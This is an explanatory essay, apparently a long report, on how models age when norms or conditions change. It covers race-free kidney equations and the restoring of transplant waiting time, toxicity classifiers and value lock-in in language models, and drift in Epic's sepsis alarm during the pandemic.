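Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations were the fair ones because they led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured filtration. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The CKD-EPI group projected a smaller fall among non-Black adults, from 25.2 to 22.0 million, and a rise among Black adults from 4.6 to 5.2 million. Given the 3.2-point difference under the old equation,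 Williams overstates how equally it treated people, but the difference under the new equation is more than twice as large.

Before publishing the new equations in 2021, the group argued that their errors are mostly smaller than the 30 percent margin that doctors accept for many decisions, and that a shared equation averages the difference over everyone. Most of the people who lose the diagnosis have a moderate loss of function. However, the averaging can move patients above the transplant threshold. A 50-year-old white man who would have scored 19.5 under the 2009 equation scores 20.7 under the new one, so his waiting time starts later. Most European laboratories did not accept this tradeoff. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, their federation still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients. This keeps the equation accurate for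 the majority.

Drug dosing raises a similar concern. Doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when filtration is low, so an estimate that is too low can deprive a Black patient of a useful treatment, and one that is too high can expose a white patient to a harmful dose. But pharmacists have long based many doses on the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which never included race, so the 2021 change did not alter those doses. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations urged a switch to race-free eGFR for medication decisions, citing accuracy and safety. The evidence is thinner for some patients who take the most dangerous drugs. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the studies behind the newer equations typically left out people with cancer.

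Critics also worried that the change could rule out some living donors, who need healthy kidneys. A Black volunteer of 40 who scored 95 with the 2009 factor would score 82 without it and about 85 under the 2021 equation, and a cautious hospital could reject the volunteer because of the lower score. Since Black patients often receive kidneys from relatives, an equation meant to help them could leave some without a donor. Transplant centres can avoid this by measuring the volunteer's kidney function directly, which they normally do before accepting anyone.

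The most accurate option is to add cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, to the 2021 equation. This nearly eliminated the error for Black participants and reduced it for the others, but it requires another lab test. The more accurate equation may also do less to equalize access to transplants. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* reports the nephrologist Elaine Ku's finding that racial differences in waiting time before dialysis persisted with the combined equation, and that the race-free creatinine equation might reduce them most. One likely reason is that kidney disease tends to progress faster in Black patients, which leaves them less time between the threshold and kidney failure. Ku's earlier work suggested letting Black patients join the list at a slightly higher level of kidney function, but that would put race back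 into the rule.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban helped people who reached the threshold afterwards, but thousands of Black patients were already on the list with start dates that the old factor had delayed, or with no start date at all. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to correct those dates, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

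According to Poff's briefing, the committees that drafted the rule first made it voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Most of the pressure during public comment was for a mandatory rule, so the final version required every kidney transplant program to review its waiting list within 365 days of 5 January 2023. The committees rejected giving every affected patient the same amount of waiting time, because the factor had delayed some people far longer than others. Instead, they required hospitals to prove each case with a dated laboratory result. A patient whose estimate fell from 22 to 19 without the factor qualified from the date of that result, but one whose estimate fell from 14 to 11 did not, because both figures were below 20.

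The committees found it harder to agree on patients on dialysis. Some members wanted to exclude them because their old records would be hard to find and because a late referral, which can happen to anyone, might have caused their delay. Others replied that an inflated estimate could itself cause a late referral. The committees included these patients, with the same requirement for proof.

Proof was possible largely because national laboratories had printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Hospitals with only one figure could recalculate the other with any race-free equation, so the outcome could depend on which equation they chose. A Black man of 50 who scores 19.5 on the 2009 equation without the race factor scores 20.7 on the 2021 equation, and he would gain waiting time only if the hospital used the 2009 one.

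In March 2026 Rohan Khazanchi, Martha Pavlakis and colleagues published the main national study of the policy, comparing transplant rates before and after it among 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. According to ConsultantLive, 21,119 people got back a total of 51,061 years of waiting time. The median was 1.7 years and the maximum was 21.2. The mean works out at 2.4 years, well above the median, because a minority had lost a great deal of time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work.

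Other candidates did not become less likely to get a transplant. An editorial published with the study took this as evidence against the fear that Black patients' gains would reduce other patients' chances. Khazanchi was more careful, telling Oza (2026) in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that a growing supply of kidneys might explain the result. That caution is justified, because moving some patients up a waiting list moves others down. If every extra kidney had come from the other 124,970 candidates, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which a study could easily miss.

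The requirement for proof left many people out. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who were flagged for review on the national list. Only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result on file, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died. Patients whose results came from routine dialysis blood tests were less likely to succeed, since those tests usually came too late to show when the patients had crossed the threshold. In many cases, the missing results could have been on file at another hospital. Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find old results at other clinics.

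People who first learned of their kidney disease in an emergency room lacked the years of regular blood tests that could prove the delay. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might even worsen such inequities. The policy also did nothing for people who were never referred because of the factor, or who died before 2023. ConsultantLive reported that the rise in transplants among Black candidates had flattened by May 2026, and experts pointed to the obstacles that keep people from reaching the list. A one-time correction of dates would be expected to produce this pattern, because the patients it moved up the list leave once they receive their kidneys.

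Other specialties now face the same problem. A growing number have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Khazanchi has called for a remedy for race-adjusted lung tests, which affect how much compensation injured workers receive. The transplant network could restore lost waiting time by changing a date in its own records, but compensating a worker whose claim failed years ago would require finding both the old test and the money.

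## Toxicity filters and language models when moral norms move

The only test of whether a comment is offensive is whether people take offence, and people disagree about that and change their minds. Nobody can check a toxicity label against an independent measurement, the way doctors can check an equation that estimates kidney function against a directly measured filtration rate.

A toxicity classifier scores text for offensiveness so that a website can hide or review comments that score above a chosen cut-off. To build one, a company collects comments and pays people to rate them. Suppose five raters read "OK boomer, go back to bed" and one of them calls it toxic. The company labels the comment 0.2, or "not toxic" if it goes by majority, and then fits a model that predicts such labels from the words. Five older raters might have produced a label of 0.8, and the original five might answer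 differently in ten years, but the label doesn't show who rated the comment or when. The mortgage lender's archive had the same weakness, since it recorded what loan officers thought was right at the time.

### Perspective API

Researchers have relied on Perspective API more than any other classifier. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run the free service since 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers on the service, reports that the API processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

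Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to raters required only one of these two conditions, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

Early versions of Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. This can happen when most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, because the model learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The usual remedy is to train the model on more harmless sentences that contain the word. Jigsaw published the error and ran a public competition on it, which few commercial providers would have done. Later studies still found that Perspective flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often. Perspective also scored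 an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Without records of the raters, nobody outside Jigsaw can establish whether the dialect problem came from who the raters were, the instructions Jigsaw gave them or the texts they rated.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that comparing the same language models at different times led to different conclusions. As Hartmann and colleagues recount, the study rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The newer version may have corrected old mistakes, or its raters may have been more tolerant, but an outsider can't tell which.

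Google and DeepMind also used Perspective's scores to remove offensive text from the training data for language models, and researchers used the scores to grade what language models wrote. If the classifier wrongly removed text in a dialect, a model learned less of that dialect, and grading its output with the same classifier could not reveal the loss.

The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it. They found no replacement with both a clear definition of what it measures and versions that users can pin. For example, the model behind OpenAI's free moderation service may change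 while the name stays the same.

### Training on one period and testing on another

To measure how quickly a classifier's performance declines, researchers train it on posts from one period and test it on later ones. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Florio and colleagues for drops of more than 10 to 15 percent. Florio's group trained two classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on about 2,000 immigration-related tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged tweets that are hateful with the share of hateful tweets that are flagged. Over the six months, the better classifier's F1 for hateful tweets fell from 0.56 to 0.33.

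At least part of that fall came from a change in the base rate, meaning how common hateful tweets were, rather than from rapid ageing. Hateful tweets made up 32.5 percent of the September sample and 8.6 percent of the February one. In September the classifier flagged 54 percent of the hateful tweets and about 17 percent of the harmless ones. If it had flagged the same shares in February, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.32, because false alarms make up more of the flagged posts when hate is rare. Training on the preceding months' tweets instead raised the February score to 0.43, which is better evidence of ageing.

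Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Hatevolution*, with 20 models and Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the period. F1 scores for these posts fell unevenly, from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.49 to 0.44 for Perspective. The paper suggests that models rely too heavily on older meanings, which are more common in their training text. But hateful posts became rarer here too. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half to 29 percent. That drop alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.64.

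The models' ranking on these dated posts had little relation to their ranking on four standard hate speech benchmarks. The correlations were slightly negative, but with so few models, none was clearly different from zero. A developer who picks a filter by its benchmark score therefore has little evidence about how well it will work on next year's posts.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared classifiers' performance on random test posts and on later ones. It attributed most of the drop on later posts to changes of topic, and found a larger drop in datasets that covered a long period or that researchers had collected with keywords about particular events. A classifier trained on arguments about one election may do badly on arguments about the next, even if people's idea of abuse hasn't changed. Broader training data helps. On Persian posts from 2013 to 2022,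 *ParsHate* (2026) got more stable results from a model trained on all the years together than from models trained on single years.

### New words and new standards

Some of the change is only in vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that left the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10 percent of the time. Perspective changed its classification in 3 percent of cases and had the best overall score, so a classifier with doubtful labels can still handle new words well.

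Old words that gain a second, offensive meaning are harder for toxicity filters to handle. "Gammon" still means ham, but in Britain it is now also a political insult. Franzese and colleagues compiled a list of 19 such words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", by checking dictionary senses against newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They had to hide the words from the language model that helped sort them, because such models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it always had been.

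A reclaimed slur can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting from a friend. Retraining cannot solve this for a classifier that receives only the text, as Perspective does, because distinguishing the two uses requires information about who is speaking to whom.

All of these cases can occur without people changing their view of what is acceptable. When that view does change, an old joke with no unfamiliar words or hidden meaning can become offensive, or stop being offensive. Di Bonaventura and colleagues consider these kinds of change notoriously hard to disentangle and measure only their combined effect. A company could separate them better by having a comparable group of raters score the same old comments every year. If the words have kept their meanings and the ratings still change, the standard has probably changed. The distinction matters because a company can update a word list as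 routine maintenance, but adopting a new standard means deciding that the people who hold it are right, or at least that they should prevail.

### The norms in a language model

A language model learns norms from its training text, from people who rate its answers, and from written rules its developer trains it to follow. The text alone can have a strong effect. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examined a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had little training beyond that text. When the model summarized documents from other cultures, it often recast them in American terms, presenting Australia's gun law, for example, as a threat to liberty.

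Newer models describe other countries better, but they are less good at describing change. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer questions on subjects such as religion, obedience and national pride. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. All four models placed countries fairly close to their most recent results. However, the survey round that best matched a model's answer was on average between 4.5 years (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. Part of this lag comes from the method, because random errors can make a model's answer resemble an earlier survey but not a future one.

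The results on change do not have this problem. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced roughly half the movement. In the six countries whose values had reversed direction, the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Adding the year of the latest survey to the question made almost no difference. The study tests what a model reports about a country, which may differ from the standards it applies to a user's request. But a model that misreports how opinion has moved in Japan or Zimbabwe is an unreliable source on those countries' current norms.

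Asking a model in another language does not solve the problem. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question but did not preserve the differences between national populations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral concerns in much the same order in English and Chinese but were more lenient in Chinese.

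Values also differ between models and between versions. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports that models rely on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative human sample, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of GPT models converged on a more compact and coherent core from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

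A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how the form of a question affects a model's moral verdicts. Under the same model name, one component of this bias halved in seven weeks, while another was unchanged to three decimal places. The study found no notice of a change and could not identify its cause. Such shifts are much too fast to reflect a change in society's morals.

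### Value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when one period's values persist because widely used systems keep reproducing them. A chatbot learns the values of its time and repeats them to millions of people, and its successors learn from what those people write. People who want to change a norm may then have to persuade a public that hears the old one every day from a source it trusts.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to study this problem. They trained 18 versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, with a small and a large version for each of nine centuries. Each model stood in for the people of its century. The researchers gave the models a questionnaire on moral dilemmas and worldviews and represented each model's values as 19 numbers, so that they could measure how similar two models' values were.

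An AI system then had three tasks. The first was to keep up with the stand-ins' values as the centuries passed, and the second was to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the stand-ins also learned from the system's output, as real users might, and the score measured whether their values still moved towards those of later centuries. The researchers compared systems that adjusted to each century's preferences with systems that projected the trend forward.

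Projection had no consistent advantage over adjustment. On the anticipation task, projection scored 29.5 and adjustment 23.3 under one standard training method, but under another, adjustment scored 31.7 and projection 31.3. On the task with influence in both directions, the best scores were 39.0 for projection and 38.6 for adjustment. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models had limited ability to reflect real trends in values. Each historical model began as a modern one, and the texts were overwhelmingly in English. The scoring also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, so a system would gain points for anticipating a change for the worse.

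Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined the feedback loop more directly in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user has some private evidence and tells the system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result, and the users take the report as independent confirmation, although it partly consists of their own opinions. They become more confident and tell the system so, and the same evidence counts again. If *N* is the number of participants including the system, λ<sub>1</sub> is the weight that the system gives each user's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> is the weight that users give the system's, the group fails to settle on the truth when:

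(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief at face value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for failure. But people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so failure is not inevitable for a chatbot with a million users. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the system learns from sources other than its users.

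In a later simulation, 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a political or social question and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their opinions. Their views varied at first but converged near one extreme on all four questions. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the participants were copies of one program, were instructed to consult the authority, and received no new evidence.

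Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and do not know what caused the drops. Variety in messages is also an indirect sign of what people believe, since users may just learn which topics a chatbot handles well. Lock-in is so far a plausible mechanism with suggestive evidence, and nobody has shown that a chatbot has held back a moral change.

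### Following norms, fixing them or letting users choose

One response to changing norms is to have a deployed system follow them. This lets the public keep setting the standard and stops the maker from imposing the morals of the year the system was launched. But norms can change for the worse. Daryani and colleagues note that after the economic collapse of the early 1990s, several former Soviet states moved towards traditional values and away from those associated with tolerance and gender equality. According to Hartmann and colleagues, social media platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024 even as toxic speech has risen. A filter that followed public opinion would protect a minority least when hostility to it was most common. Following opinion may also fail to prevent lock-in. Qiu and colleagues argue in *ProgressGym* that it tends to reinforce the status quo, and if users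 have already absorbed the system's values, their opinions are no longer an independent guide.

A developer could instead keep certain norms fixed, much as a constitution protects rights from a passing majority. This helps when a later generation abandons a good rule, but it also preserves bad rules. A lender that fixed the prevailing standard in 1970 would have gone on discounting wives' wages. Nobody choosing the rules can be sure which of their own convictions will seem as wrong in fifty years. Even a fixed rule needs updating, because a ban on insults does little if its list of insults dates from 2017.

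The remaining option is to let users choose their own standards, which respects disagreement between people and between countries. Some newer classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take their definition of harm from a written policy the operator supplies. User choice works reasonably well for what a person wants to read, but it fails when the harm falls on somebody else, because a harasser would choose a filter that allows harassment. It also doesn't remove the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing a model replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and a user who has grown attached to a chatbot may be slow to notice this.

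No single policy answers all these objections, but a developer can use different policies for different standards. It can update vocabulary quickly, let readers set their own tolerance for swearing, and prevent opinion polls or individual settings from changing its protections against threats and harassment. When a standard remains in dispute, the developer can at least consult the people a change would affect, then publish the change with a date, a reason and a version number. The kidney societies did roughly this in 2021, which gave their critics a specific decision to argue against. But this process is slow, and people harmed by the old standard have to wait for it to finish.

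## A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

Hospitals have trouble checking whether a medical alarm is accurate, although it should be much easier to check than a toxicity filter because a patient either falls ill or doesn't. They learn the outcome late, define it in different ways, and change it by treating the patient. These problems have complicated efforts to evaluate the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals use.

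Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Antibiotics and fluids help most when they start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. But staff can easily overlook early signs such as fever and a fast pulse, because many patients without sepsis have them too.

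### How the alarm works

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's share of the American inpatient market at 41.3 percent. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis from the age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and procedures already in a patient's record. Epic built the model from the records of three health systems. It gives each input a fixed weight and adds the weighted inputs to produce a score from 0 to 100, so the same inputs produce the same score in any year.

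The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. When a score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off, the software alerts the staff, who decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

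### The Michigan evaluation

Michigan researchers published the best-known test of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect AUROC is 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

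At Michigan's cut-off, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of these stays involved sepsis, so about 12 percent of the alerts were right. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of the total. An alert is most useful when staff have not yet acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

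Michigan's and Epic's figures differed partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which Singh considered too imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Timing made an even larger difference. Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 Michigan stays and varied when they stopped counting its scores. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score until discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they stopped once the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model's inputs included medication orders, so a score could rise because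 a doctor had already started treatment. Stopping earlier also left the model with less data, which may account for some of the drop.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in a single study. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Any hospital could have found these weaknesses by testing the model on its own patients before turning on the alerts, but the pandemic caused a problem that no test in 2019 could have found.

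### Fewer patients and more alerts

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, using a cut-off of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
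| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would have raised the share of patients with alerts even without COVID-19, but it doesn't explain the full rise to 21 percent. Even if all the patients who stayed away had been ones without alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953, or 14 percent of the remaining 6,634 patients. The share was higher because the number of alerts also rose by 43 percent.

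Nurses at Michigan complained that there were too many alerts. The hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's committee for clinical AI, write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee made this decision. They attribute the "spurious alerting" to changes in the patient population that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

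Both the mix of patients, p(*x*), and the meaning of their symptoms, p(*y*|*x*), had changed. Fewer patients were recovering from surgery, and more had fever and breathing trouble. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 was now often due to the coronavirus, but the model gave it the same weight as before. This is real drift, like the recession that made a loan score unreliable, and people's view of what a sepsis alarm ought to do had not changed.

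How far the second part changed depends on what counts as sepsis, because the coronavirus can cause sepsis too. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* that it did so in 28.2 percent of stays with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. Finlayson and colleagues give no count of false alerts, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 for October 2018 to December 2020, but a few bad months would have had little effect on an average over that long a period.

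Pausing the alerts was reasonable even if many of them were correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Patients with bacterial sepsis lost a possible warning, but the model had missed two-thirds of cases before the pandemic, and clinicians had often begun treatment before it raised an alert.

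### How a hospital can monitor for drift

A hospital can also look for drift statistically, starting with the alert rate, which it can calculate the same day without knowing who has sepsis. The usual tool is a control chart. The hospital plots the share of patients with an alert each day and investigates when the share goes above a limit:

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of patients. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the share varies by chance. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients a day and usually gets alerts for 6 percent of them, or 24 patients. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the limit is about 9.6 percent. The hospital would investigate if 39 or more patients had alerts. If each day's patients were independent of the previous day's, chance alone would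 produce that many less than once a year. But many patients stay for several days, so a hospital should also test its limit on past records. A lower limit, at about 2.4 percent, can reveal a different fault, such as a software update that has cut off some of the model's inputs.

The 24 hospitals in the pandemic study averaged about 420 patients each. With 400 patients and a usual alert rate of 9 percent, the limit would be 13.3 percent. A hospital whose alert rate matched the average would have crossed that limit two weeks after the week of the first case, when the rate was 15 percent. This was about a week before Michigan paused its alerts, so the nurses were nearly as fast as a chart would have been. A chart of the number of alerts would have shown the problem later than a chart of the rate, because falling patient numbers hid the rise at first.

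A daily chart is poor at detecting gradual change. If the usual rate crept up from 6 to 7 percent, few days would exceed 9.6 percent. A cumulative sum chart detects such change better because it adds up the differences from the usual rate over many days, so a small but persistent excess eventually becomes obvious.

To find out whether the alerts are right, the hospital needs to check calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The alert rate isn't enough, since a real outbreak would also raise it. If a model gives 200 patients a 10 percent risk each, about 20 should develop sepsis. If only eight do, the model is overestimating the risk. The hospital may first have to work out what the scores mean. Dutta and colleagues note that in the newer version of Epic's model, a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk.

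Calibration and AUROC both depend on the ground truth, which takes time to collect. Blood cultures can take days, and hospitals assign billing codes after discharge, which for Michigan patients with sepsis followed a median stay of 11 days. AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three standard definitions, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions could mistake the change in AUROC for drift. Even under one definition, records can change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Finlayson and colleagues cite a rise in documented sepsis diagnoses that resulted from how hospitals are paid.

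*SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan with a review every quarter and a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10 percent. A quarterly review could easily have come only after the surge of April 2020 was over. But the AUROC limit would have ruled out the Epic model at Michigan before the pandemic.

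### Why a successful alarm can look like a failure

Suppose 100 patients have alerts and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The model's precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 40 percent. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40. The records then show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the measured precision is 20 percent, although the model is as accurate as before. If staff had prevented all 40 cases, the measured precision would be zero.

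Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that such figures could lead a hospital to alter or abandon a model that works. Retraining it on the new records could also do harm, because the model would learn that patients like the 20 whom staff saved are not at risk. It would then stop flagging such patients, and staff might not treat them in time.

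Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. A common research definition counts a patient as possibly infected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient who has organ damage from another cause, the records may show a case of sepsis that the model correctly predicted. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model's measured precision is too low.

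The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and see who develops sepsis. This gives an unbiased estimate but harms some patients. If each alert at the hospital with 24 alerts a day concerned a different patient, withholding one in 20 would leave about 440 patients a year without an alert. If treatment prevents 20 cases per 100 alerts, about 88 of those patients would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once the alarm is part of standard care.

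A hospital could track deaths from sepsis instead, which requires no withholding. But deaths may fall because of the season or a better treatment, or fail to fall because staff ignore an accurate model. Another proposal is to add treatment to the model as an input. This works only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable, and they rarely are, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest.

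Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alarm prevents and correcting the measured precision accordingly:

true precision = measured precision − (effect of the model on the sepsis rate ÷ share of patients with an alert)

If the 100 alerts came from 1,000 patients, then 10 percent of patients had an alert, and preventing 20 cases lowered the sepsis rate by 2 percentage points. The correction gives 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10), or 0.40, which is the true figure. In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the correct values. But the hospital has to know how well the treatment works, and it can't fully test whether it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it would have to be adapted for a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

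The easiest way to test a model without its alerts influencing care is to run it silently before launch, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues did this in the Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024 and found no drift from week to week. But a silent test ends when the alerts begin, and the hospital needs continuous monitoring from then on.

### Version 2

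Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organizations still used version 1. Michigan went back to version 1 for its alerts at some point after the pause, then replaced it with version 2 in late 2024.

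Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the cut-off was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1. The cut-off needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

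The alerts are still mostly false. Staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Version 2 also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then, and at Michigan they made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of the total.

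Version 2 seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Dutta and colleagues found that, under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, its AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

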